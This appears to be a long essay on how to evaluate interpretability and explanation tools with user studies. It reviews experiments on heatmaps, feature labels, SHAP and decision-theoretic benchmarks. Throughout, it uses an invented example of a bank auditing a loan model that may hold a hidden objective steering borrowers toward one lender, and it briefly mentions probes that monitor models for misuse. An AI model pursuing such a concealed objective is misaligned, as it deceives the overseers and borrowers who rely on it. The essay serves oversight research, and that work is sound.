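Neither word intrusion nor the image tasks measure whether a feature affects the behaviour an overseer is worried about. Suppose a borrower pastes a lender's leaflet into her question. The feature "advertising copy" becomes strongly active because the model is processing an advertisement, and an auditor names it correctly. But the model might still recommend that lender with the feature switched off, in which case the feature's activity is not evidence of steering. The occlusion task of Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covers only the causes of a unit's activity. An overseer also needs to know its effects, and to test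 that, researchers would have to ask participants to predict how the output changes when a feature is switched off.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output for a given input. The simplest version can be trivial, because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for example, approximates a model around one input by a weighted sum of a few features, and its display includes the output that this sum predicts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by having people study explanations of some inputs and predict the output for others.

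The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again.

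Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that a student couldn't score well by judging the review herself and assuming the model agreed. They also required an answer for every input, because a method that explains only a few cases would look better if people could skip the rest. In a counterfactual version, students saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an edited copy of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people to find the edit themselves, which is harder to run at scale.

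Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with students. Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Two kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy. LIME raised it by 11 points on incomes (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and explanations that compared the input with a similar learned example raised it by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test (interval about 1 to 18).

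Even these gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, grouped by type of data and type of test, and about one would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance if no explanation helped anyone. Most of the remaining intervals extended 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, so the study could also have missed useful gains. Every student received explanations the second time, so any improvement might partly be due to practice. Practice probably contributed little, because students who saw a combination of the other four explanations improved by only 0.3 points on the income data.

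Students rated that combination among the best, and in general their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped on the counterfactual test, so researchers can't replace the test with a questionnaire. Predicting a model's answers also differs from overseeing it. A volunteer who learns that the bank's model always recommends the same lender will predict its answers perfectly, and she may have learned this from the examples rather than the panel. To oversee the model, she still has to decide whether that lender offers the best loans.

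### Heatmaps and the answer that counts as correct

A simulation task measures different things depending on which answer researchers score as correct. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of angry and happy faces that a network had classified. The workers first saw only the 5% of pixels that a heatmap method had ranked most important, then gradually more, up to 60%. At each of ten steps they answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

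Workers recognised the emotion earliest with guided backpropagation, a heatmap method that discards negative influences as it traces the output back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation came second, and the plain gradient, the simplest kind of heatmap, came last. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible.

However, Biessmann and Refiano scored the answers against the true emotion, not the network's output. A heatmap that reveals a smile can therefore score well whether or not the network used the smile. The network classified only 59% of the 114 faces correctly, while answering "happiness" every time would have been right for 61%. There is no particular reason to expect a faithful picture of what such a network relies on to help people recognise emotions.

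Guided backpropagation may have done best in Biessmann and Refiano's task simply because its heatmaps show faces clearly. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts guided backpropagation in this group because its heatmap stays much the same even after drastic changes to the network. This is disputed, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test that the method passes. Biessmann and Refiano could have settled whether the clear faces explain their result by adding an edge detector as a fourth condition.

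They also report that workers repeated the network's mistakes more often with guided backpropagation, and interpret this as undue trust in the algorithm. But the workers never saw the network's answer. There were only two emotions to choose from, so anyone who misjudged a face that the network had also misjudged necessarily gave the same answer. Workers with guided backpropagation also chose "I don't know" less often, which by itself would produce more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

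### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

An overseer mostly needs to know when a model is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues built two tasks around this in *HIVE* (2022), mainly using a network that identifies bird species. They hid the species names so participants could not rely on their own knowledge. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one.

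Kim and colleagues compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. GradCAM draws a heatmap for an ordinary network. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of an image, and its heatmap shows that evidence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with parts of training images.

| Results on birds | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
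| Agreement: correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Agreement: wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Distinction: right choice when the model was correct (chance 25%) | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Distinction: right choice when the model was wrong (chance 25%) | 26.4% | 32.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the agreement task, people accepted most of the wrong predictions with every method. If accepted correct predictions count as hits and accepted wrong ones as false alarms, *d*′ is only about 0.15 for GradCAM and 0.5 for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The data do not show that the explanations caused this trust, because nobody in the study judged predictions without an explanation. People who know nothing about birds might accept two thirds of predictions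 even without one.

The distinction task avoids this problem, since nobody can accept all four options. People using GradCAM did well on it when the model was right, but they were at chance when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help.

BagNet's results also include a failure that graphical perception research would predict. BagNet adds up the values in each heatmap and chooses the species with the largest total, so the heatmaps on the screen fully determine its output. Yet when Kim and colleagues asked participants which of the four species the model had chosen, participants were right 50% of the time when the model was correct and 30% when it was wrong. People can't reliably add up shades of red over an area by eye. Four bars showing the totals would probably solve that problem, but they would not show whether the model had identified the bird correctly.

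Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are still far from real use, and that bird experts working with such a model would be better participants. But the tasks are cheap; the GradCAM distinction study, for example, cost $70.

### Software in place of participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that using their task to test all of Inception V1, which has roughly 7,000 units, would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. An SAE can have far more features than Inception V1 has units. The researchers released their data partly so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human testing.

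*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes one. A program takes the forced-choice test itself. It compares each test image with nine images that strongly activate the unit, and keeps the highest similarity:

sim(*x*, references) = max over *k* = 1, …, 9 of sim(*x*, *x*ₖ).

The program chooses the image with the higher value. The paper compares several similarity measures with the responses that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected, and claims that the program approximates human judgements faithfully. The human responses cover only individual units, but the paper also uses the program to score other directions in a network's activity. SAE features are such directions, so using the program on them assumes that it still matches human judgements there.

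Cruder substitutes for human participants have not matched their results. Biessmann and Refiano measured the network's accuracy on their masked face images, but this gave no clear ranking of the three heatmap methods. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in the prediction and three measures of how well a GradCAM heatmap covers the object in the image. The similarity program has an advantage over these scores because it performs the participants' own task. The scores measure something else and are useful only if people care about the same property.

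For language models, researchers can have another model do the forward simulation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had one model write a description of a neuron and then had a model predict, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each word. They scored each description by how closely the predicted activity matched the actual activity. People who judged the descriptions tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones, more consistently when the scores were further apart. The bank could reasonably use such scores to discard its worst labels, but the scores don't measure what an auditor concludes from a good label.

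### A test of a circuit display

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a display much closer to the bank's. ELIA is a web application that shows the internals of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One page has heatmaps of influential words, another places a prompt on a map of task types, and a third graphs how features influence one another. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A second model, which can process images, explains each display in plain language.

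Eighteen computer science students, most with little or moderate experience of language models, spent about an hour with all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices scored 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

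The data do not support this well. The study, as described, has no group that used the displays without the written explanations, so the questions may have been easy. Novices made about one mistake for every two people, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference. The correlation was 0.30, but with 18 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Users also often asked the facilitator for context, so some of what they understood may have come from the facilitator. Users' comments are more informative than their scores. Many felt overwhelmed by displays that showed too much at once, such as the main graph, and they found the heatmaps confusing.

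Eidt and Feldhus checked separately whether the features in the graph matter. Switching off the features and paths that ELIA had identified changed the probability of the model's output much more than switching off random ones. They also compared the claims in the written explanations with the underlying data, partly using the same model that had written them, and counted 87 to 100% of them as verified, depending on the display. The students, however, answered questions about what the displays showed and did not have to decide whether the model was safe to use. Eidt and Feldhus say that showing ELIA's advantages will require studying how professionals use it over longer periods.

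## The case for realistic tasks

Eidt and Feldhus's students had an hour, a fixed set of pages, and questions that the researchers could already answer, whereas professionals have their own goals, a deadline and other ways of finding things out. Researchers who favour realistic tasks think these professional conditions largely determine whether a tool is useful, and that a study without them therefore measures something other than usefulness. In the one-day audit, for instance, the auditor decides whether to look at the panel. She can also question the model or ask a colleague, so the panel is worth having only if it adds to what she can learn in those ways. The two-feature study can't test whether it does, because its volunteers have nothing else to look at.

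In *The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation*, Plaisant (2004) made a similar argument about visualisation software. She called laboratory studies the backbone of evaluation but complained that they left out what people need to know before they adopt a tool. A manager reading the results would wonder what would have happened if the participants had trained for longer, used their own data, chosen their own questions or talked to colleagues. Most experiments asked people to locate or identify items, and few asked them to compare, cluster or correlate.

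The choice of tasks can also decide the result. In Plaisant's experiments, tools did better or worse depending on the task, so an overall score favours the tool that suits the most common tasks. Bars would probably do best if eight of the bank's ten test questions asked which feature is strongest, but a simple count might do better if eight asked whether a feature keeps returning across fifty answers. Pandey, Syeda and Borkin warn that researchers who pick tasks ad hoc may test the wrong ones or miss some of the goals a display should support.

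Some uses of a display don't fit into a short session. Biologists may study one dataset for months, moving between several tools, and end up answering questions they did not have when they started. Valuable discoveries can also be rare. Suppose that in one audit out of 50, the panel reveals an objective the auditor would otherwise have missed. This might well make the panel worthwhile, but a study of eight audits would have only a 15% chance of including at least one such case.

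### Long-term case studies

*Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (Shneiderman and Plaisant, 2006) proposes a method for this. Researchers spend several weeks or months with three to five experts who use the tool on their own problems. The researchers first record how the experts work now and what they would count as a professional success. They then train the experts, log their use of the tool, visit and interview them regularly, and write down failures as well as successes. They also encourage the experts to use whatever tool is best for the job. If the bank's auditors stopped opening the panel after two weeks, the researchers would record that as a result. A laboratory study would miss it because participants have to keep looking at the panel.

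Plaisant acknowledged that case studies take a lot of time and that their results may not be replicable or general. She also noted that researchers may be unable to attribute a success to the display, because people draw on many sources when they make decisions. Shneiderman and Plaisant's method makes attribution harder in one respect, because the researcher works with the experts so closely as to be almost their assistant. If an auditor finds a hidden objective with an interpretability researcher's help, that help may have contributed more than the panel did.

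Repeating the study at other banks would help show whether the result generalizes, and the researchers can compare it with a record of earlier audits, though neither is as good as a control group. But the objection has less force when the result is negative. If all five auditors had training, time and a researcher on hand, and still found no use for the panel, the bank has good reason not to buy it, even though it doesn't know how auditors elsewhere would have done.

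Realistic tasks also put researchers off. Plaisant helped organise a visualisation contest in 2003 with three kinds of tree-shaped data and about 40 general tasks, plus open-ended ones from each field. The contest received eight entries in five months, and none used the small evolutionary tree, probably because its tasks were realistic enough to require working with biologists. The judges struggled to compare the entries because the tasks were vague and entrants mostly described their systems' features instead of what they had found in the data. The organisers therefore planned a 2004 contest with one dataset and far fewer tasks.

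### Counting insights

If people choose their own questions, researchers can't mark the answers against a key. *The Value of Information Visualization* makes this point about the whole field, because the usual aim of a visualisation is to "amplify cognition", which has no easily measured ground truth.

Saraiya, North and Duca (2005) tried to measure insight in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*. They gave each of 30 people one of five tools for examining gene activity and one of three datasets. The participants had no set tasks. They explored the data while thinking aloud and stopped when they felt they would learn nothing more. The researchers counted each observation about the data as one insight. They noted when it occurred, whether it was correct, whether the participant had been looking for it and whether it led to a new hypothesis. An expert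 in the field also rated each insight's value from 1 to 5. The researchers could then compare tools by the number of insights, their total value and the time people took to reach the first one.

An auditor using the panel might remark that "lender names" is active in an answer about repayment periods, which would be worth 1 point. Later she notices that this happens mainly when the borrower sounds unsure, which might be worth 3 points. If she then suspects that the model steers hesitant borrowers towards one lender, the expert might award 5. A multiple-choice test would probably have missed all three observations, because its designers would have had to think of them in advance.

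Carpendale observes that insight is hard to define, and therefore hard to measure, because what counts as an insight probably varies from person to person. Talkative participants will also seem to have more insights. Saraiya and colleagues had 30 people for 15 combinations of tool and dataset, or about two people for each, so one talkative person could change the results considerably.

With interpretability tools, the remarks are also harder to judge. A biologist can often check a remark about genes against what her field already knows, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the inside of the bank's model, so an expert rating the auditor's remarks would be tempted to give high marks to whatever sounds plausible. The bank could test some of the remarks, for example by switching off the "lender names" feature and checking whether the recommendations change. Without such tests, a panel with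 wrong but suggestive labels could score very well.

### Choosing a test to fit the design decision

*A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) divides visualisation design into four levels, each of which takes the decisions of the level above as given. Munzner argues that each level can fail in its own way and needs its own test.

| Level | How the panel could fail | A suitable test |
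|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | Auditors don't have the problem that it addresses | Observing and interviewing auditors; later, checking whether they use it |
| Data and task abstraction | It describes single answers, but auditors need patterns across many | A field study of auditors doing their own work |
| Visual encoding and interaction | Auditors misread the shades or bars | A laboratory experiment such as the two-feature study |
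| Algorithm | It takes too long to load | Measuring time and memory |

Munzner's rule is that a mistake at one level spoils everything below it. If auditors need to see patterns across many answers, a panel that describes one answer at a time won't meet that need, however clear its descriptions are. The two-feature study can't detect this mistake because it tests only the third level. But the rule also limits realistic studies. If auditors abandon the panel, the bank can't tell from usage logs alone whether the labels were unreadable or the whole idea was wrong.

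For interpretability tools, the model must also account for accuracy, since feature labels are only hypotheses. The information on the panel could be false even if it addresses the right problem with the right kind of data, in a readable format and without delay.

Lam and colleagues (2012) reached a similar position in *Empirical Studies in Information Visualization*, after reviewing more than 800 publications. They sorted the evaluations into seven scenarios by what the researchers wanted to know. Four concern the work that people do with a visualisation: their existing work practices, how they analyse data and reason about it, how they communicate and how they collaborate. The last three scenarios concern the visualisation itself: how well users perform with it, what they think of it and how good its algorithms are. The large majority of published evaluations fell into these last three.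 Lam and colleagues recommend choosing the scenario before the method, which would stop the bank from running a perceptual experiment just because it knows how to run one.

### Data scientists with two popular tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use two widely available tools. One displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates its score by adding up a separate function of each input, *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + …, so a plot of each function shows exactly what the model does with that input. The other, SHAP, explains a model that people can't read directly by splitting each prediction into a baseline plus a contribution from every input, using a rule from game theory for sharing credit fairly.

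The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they meet in their work. They built six such problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38. Because the researchers had put the problems in, they knew what there was to find, even though the participants could explore freely.

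Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked through the task in person, six with the GAM and five with SHAP. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. The researchers scored generously, asking directly about the affected inputs and giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. An overseer who had to decide where to look would probably have found fewer problems.

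Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the displays to explain problems away. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Two others lost faith in the tools because they couldn't tell what the numbers meant.

The first study had only eleven participants, all from one company, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey and kept 197 responses. The survey used the same data and models, but respondents saw the results of other people's exploration instead of exploring for themselves. Half saw the real displays, and the other half saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

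The GAM was easier to use than SHAP. Respondents answered more questions about its displays correctly, and with less mental effort. Those results alone would have favored the GAM. But when the researchers also asked how ready the model was for deployment, they found no significant difference between the GAM and SHAP, or between real and rearranged displays. About two thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment. The rearranged displays made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but apparently not enough to change their recommendation.

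Skill at reading the displays may still matter. Survey respondents who read them more accurately tended to rate the model as less ready, even after the researchers controlled for experience and other factors. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply both read better and hesitate more. In any case, fewer than 6% of respondents could accurately describe what the score axis meant in any of the displays, and about half had no idea or got it wrong.

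Everyone in both studies used a tool, so the results don't show that the displays made people overlook problems. People might have found even fewer problems without them. The two tools also explained different models, though of nearly equal accuracy, so the difference between the tools isn't only in their displays. No respondent was actually going to deploy a model. Kaur and colleagues say they can't be certain their setting was realistic enough, and that longer studies might show other patterns of behaviour.

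### Three interfaces for one audit

A study can use a realistic task and still compare groups. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 non-experts to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person used either a basic interface, one with a tool for masking parts of an image, or one with a tool for filtering the captions.

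Participants noticed different things with each interface. With the masking tool, they tested how particular visual cues and their context affected a caption. They could, for example, cover an apron and see whether the model still wrote "woman". The filtering tool helped them see broader differences in the language the model used for men and women. If the researchers had asked everyone whether a certain object influenced a certain caption, the masking tool would probably have performed better, and they would have learnt little about what the filtering tool is good for.

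However, noticing different things doesn't mean that either group audited better. A company that wanted to know whether its captions were biased overall would need a standard for judging which group's findings were closer to the truth. Participants also worked with narrower material than an auditor would. A review on CHI 2026 map quotes the researchers' statement that they selected 80 images for gender bias in occupational settings and gave everyone the same set. If the model's main problem was something else, participants could hardly have discovered it.

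Other audit studies have also recruited reasonable numbers of participants. *Vipera* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with 24 people experienced in auditing AI, and *WeAudit* (2025) reports a three-week study in which 45 users audited the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed by interviews with ten practitioners. All of these tools help people explore a model's outputs, which most users can judge for themselves. Recruiting 45 people who can make sense of a list of SAE features would be much harder.

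### Eight overseers over three months

Even a one-day audit is too short to show what happens when oversight becomes routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Alongside their normal teaching, the tutors read anonymised logs of the students' chats with the assistant and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

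The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one eventually stopped wanting to read the chats. They couldn't see whether their feedback had any effect, and it led to only one change in the assistant, which the researchers made in week 9. They also didn't know what they were aiming for. One tutor realised that he or she had criticised something in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. Participants in short experiments seldom have this problem, because the experimenter has already decided which answers are correct.

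In the same week the researchers added several features to the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page where they could share interesting ones. They also used features in unplanned ways, which the researchers would not have seen by testing each feature separately with set instructions. One tutor used a function for messaging students to send corrections meant for the AI, and another used the "save for later" button to collect cases to discuss with colleagues.

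The study has nearly all the weaknesses that critics of realistic research point to. It took place on one course with eight people, too few for statistical tests. It had no control group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, which were introduced at the same time as the one change to the assistant. The tutors' comments didn't always match their questionnaire answers. In the second workshop they praised the new sense of community, but in the questionnaires all but one rated the task as equally sociable or less sociable than before. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study provides little evidence about whether the oversight worked.

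The bank could therefore use the study as evidence about what can go wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that a filter improves oversight by a particular amount. The tutors read chat logs rather than displays of model internals, but an auditor who checks panels every week could get just as bored and be just as unsure what the bank wants her to report. An hour-long test would not reveal either problem.

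### Whether explanations improve decisions

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and 370 effects that compares people working with an AI system with people alone and with the system alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to make decisions. Giving people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference.

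Suppose a model assesses 90% of loan applications correctly, a clerk 80%, and the two together 87%. The clerk does better with the model's help, but the bank would have done better still by accepting all of the model's assessments. An explanation should help the clerk work out which assessments to overrule. If explanations did this reliably, experiments that included them should have clearly better results.

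This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Their average covers many kinds of explanation, a few of which may work well. Many of the experiments were short tasks with paid online workers, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that realistic studies would get different results. A few researchers have tested explanations with professionals on real cases, for instance in fraud detection. The meta-analysis still undermines the assumption that giving people an explanation will improve their decisions.

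### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to make similar demands of their own field. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved to an approach it calls pragmatic. The team argues that researchers need regular feedback from concrete tasks that stand in for their final goal, and that they can do useful work without a near-complete understanding of a model. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It also wants researchers to compare their methods with strong simple alternatives, such as improving the training data.

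This supports realistic tasks, but not necessarily user studies. Many of the team's intended applications don't involve an overseer reading a display. One is a probe, a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Researchers can test a probe by counting how many cases it catches. For applied work more generally, the team would like to judge a method by whether real users, or at least people outside interpretability research, use it in production.

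Busy people drop tools that waste their time, so adoption is a demanding test in one way, but it can't establish that a tool is good. Several of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted SHAP and the GAM software because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". If auditors choose a panel because other banks have it, its popularity will grow whether or not it has ever revealed a hidden objective.

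In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong, which is closer to an overseer's job. Experts would see predictions, some with known errors, and researchers would record how many errors they catch, how fast, and how often they reject a correct prediction. Other experts would do the same task with no explanation, with the model's own account of its reasoning, or with an ordinary saliency map. An explanation that persuades an expert to accept a wrong answer would count as a failure. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet, but a bank could adopt the design as it stands.

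Barez goes further and suggests that an explanation must have captured something real if it reveals an error the expert couldn't see before. That doesn't follow, because a false explanation can also prompt the expert to look again and find the error. His plan does include a separate check, in which researchers alter the parts of the model that are important according to the explanation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

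One of Barez's examples shows how much depends on what counts as "known errors". A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model's suggested diagnosis is a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model largely ignored the flight, and Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, and many doctors would worry about a blood clot in the lungs. An expert who "corrected" the model towards jet lag would be scored as successful in this example, but might send home a patient who needed urgent treatment.

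## The case for specifying the decision before choosing the task

Barez's expert would get credit for choosing jet lag because nobody had worked out what a doctor with that information should do. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and her collaborators think many user studies have this problem, whether their tasks are simple or realistic. In their view, researchers must first state what participants can do, what they are uncertain about, what each outcome is worth and what information they have. Without those details, nobody can calculate the best possible score or the score of someone who never looked at the display.

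Suppose auditors with the panel reach the right verdict on 80% of models. That is impressive if nobody could do better than 82%, but poor if an auditor could have scored 90% by approving every model unseen.

### The parts of a decision problem

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) take their definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and information economics. A decision problem has a set of actions and a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown when the person decides. It also includes a scoring rule *S*(*a*, *θ*), which gives the payoff for taking action *a* in state *θ*, and a joint probability distribution, which specifies how often each signal *v* (whatever the person sees) occurs together with each state. This distribution also determines the prior, the probability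 of each state before the person sees a signal.

At the bank, the state is whether a loan model has a hidden objective, and the actions are to release the model or hold it back. The following numbers are invented. Releasing a model with a hidden objective loses the bank 100 points, releasing one without a hidden objective loses none, and holding back any model loses 20. As in the earlier example, 10 models in 100 have a hidden objective, and the "advertising copy" feature is strongly active in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90.

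Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these numbers and always takes the action with the best expected score. Without the panel, it has only the prior. Releasing a model costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 points on average and holding it back costs 20, so it releases everything. Its average score of −10 is the rational baseline:

*R*∅ = max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)].

With the panel, the reasoner can treat the two groups of models differently. If the feature is strongly active, the probability of a hidden objective is 8/26, or about 31%. Otherwise it is 2/74, or about 3%. Holding a model back is worth 20 points only if the probability is above 20%, so the reasoner holds back the 26 models and releases the 74. This costs 26 × 20 + 2 × 100 = 720 points per 100 models, for an average score of −7.2. That is the rational benchmark:

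*R*_V = E over *v* of [max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*) | *v*]].

The difference, Δ = *R*_V − *R*∅ = 2.8 points per model, is the value of information. If the feature is the only evidence, no auditor can beat the baseline by more than this on average, however clear the panel is.

The value of information depends on the payoffs as well as the panel. If holding a model back meant losing 40 points, the reasoner would release even the 26 suspicious ones, because a 31% chance of losing 100 points is better than a certain loss of 40. The value of information would then be zero, even for an auditor who read the panel perfectly.

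### Scores that look better or worse than they are

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, used these benchmarks to reanalyse two award-winning experiments. In one, people used predictions of a bus's arrival time, shown in various formats, to decide when to leave for the stop. The original researchers reported that with one of the best formats, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always chose the same time would earn 90 to 96% of the optimum on average, depending on the payoffs. Participants also had little reason to consult the display, since using it perfectly would have raised their pay by only 2 to 7%.

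A comparison between displays can also be unfair by design if one display omits information needed for the decision. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented experiment about whether to salt a car park. The forecast always has a mean of 5°C, and only its spread varies, so even an ideal reasoner shown only the mean can score no better than the baseline of −7.96. With displays that include the spread, the same reasoner can score −5.69. If participants did worse with the mean, that result would not be evidence of how well they read it. The bank would have the same problem if it compared a panel of ten features with a heatmap, because the two differ in content as well as format.

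The benchmarks also help researchers find where people lose points. Suppose auditors rate the probability of a hidden objective at 15% when the feature is strongly active and at 5% when it is not. Both ratings are below 20%, so they release every model and score −10, as if they had never seen the panel. But an ideal reasoner who saw only their ratings, and knew how often models with each rating had a hidden objective, would hold back the models rated 15% and score −7.2. These auditors have read the panel perfectly but need help interpreting probabilities, so redesigning the bars would not help them.

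Wu and colleagues call the reasoner's score with people's responses the calibrated score, *R*_B. They divide the shortfall into belief loss, (*R*_V − *R*_B)/Δ, which measures information missing from people's responses, and optimisation loss, (*R*_B − *B*)/Δ, where *B* is people's actual score. In the bus experiment, optimisation loss was a large part of the shortfall. In the other experiment, participants decided whether to hire a player for a fantasy sports team and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player. Their estimates scored much worse than their decisions, but calibration recovered a good part of the difference. Participants had apparently read the displays but struggled to express what they had learnt as a probability.

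### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline add that researchers can conclude that people decided badly only if they gave them enough information to work out the best decision. They imagine a study of whether people rely too much on AI advice when booking flights. Participants see the flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the model's confidence. They know that the model is right 80% of the time and that every wrong decision costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure refers to. People who also see an explanation follow wrong advice more often, and the study's researchers blame the explanation for over-reliance. But the participants cannot calculate the chance of a delay, so the study has no standard for judging whether they relied on the advice too much.

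A participant who is given the necessary information can still lose points by starting from the wrong prior, failing to extract the information from the display, updating her beliefs incorrectly, or choosing a poor action given her beliefs. She may also have misunderstood the task. If researchers withhold the prior or the payoffs, they can't distinguish any of these errors from a reasonable guess about what they wanted.

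Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to find the best decision, and only 7 scored the decisions by the rule they had used to pay participants.

If the bank randomly assigns auditors to work with or without the panel, and those with it are right more often, the bank can still conclude that the panel caused the improvement. Hullman and colleagues accept this. Their criticism is only that the bank can't conclude that the auditors without the panel decided badly, or that those with it should have done better.

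Hullman and colleagues argue that people in the real world have their own goals, even if nobody has written them down, but participants given vague instructions have to guess the researchers' goals. This is a reply to those who favour realistic tasks and might argue that vague instructions are more realistic because real overseers work with vague goals, as the tutors in Faas and colleagues' study did. In an experiment with vague instructions, one auditor might guess that missing a hidden objective is the worst mistake and hold back many models, while another might guess that all errors count equally and hold back few. The researchers could easily mistake these different guesses for a difference in skill.

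Clear instructions don't make a task relevant, though. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote, but their votes don't affect the simulated result. If the researchers add a cost for voting and explain how they generate the result, the problem becomes well defined. The best decision is then never to vote, so the study measures how many people misunderstood the instructions.

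The two-feature study meets these standards fairly well. The state is which feature is more active, guessing scores 50%, and a perfect reader scores 100% with either bars or shades of grey. Wu and colleagues say that Cleveland and McGill's position and length experiment also fits their framework. The one-day audit does worse because every auditor examines the same model. An ideal reasoner who knew the design would conclude that the model had a hidden objective without opening the panel, so the baseline would equal the benchmark. To fix this, the researchers would have to include models without a hidden objective and tell the auditors roughly how common they are.

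### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same benchmarks to explanations of AI models. They distinguish what an explanation could add from what it does add. For example, suppose for now that the loan models' answers contain all the evidence in the panel, but auditors find it harder to see in the answers. The figures are again invented.

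| Who decides on 100 models | Held back | Hidden objectives caught | Average score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner with only the prior | 0 | 0 of 10 | −10.0 | 90% |
| Auditors without the panel | 17 | 5 of 10 | −8.4 | 83% |
| Auditors with the panel | 24 | 7 of 10 | −7.8 | 80% |
| Ideal reasoner with all the evidence | 26 | 8 of 10 | −7.2 | 80% |

The theoretic value of explanation is *R*_X − *R*∅, where *X* is the information about the case that people could in principle use. Here it is 2.8 points. This value is the same for every explanation of *X*, because it measures the most that any of them could help on the task.

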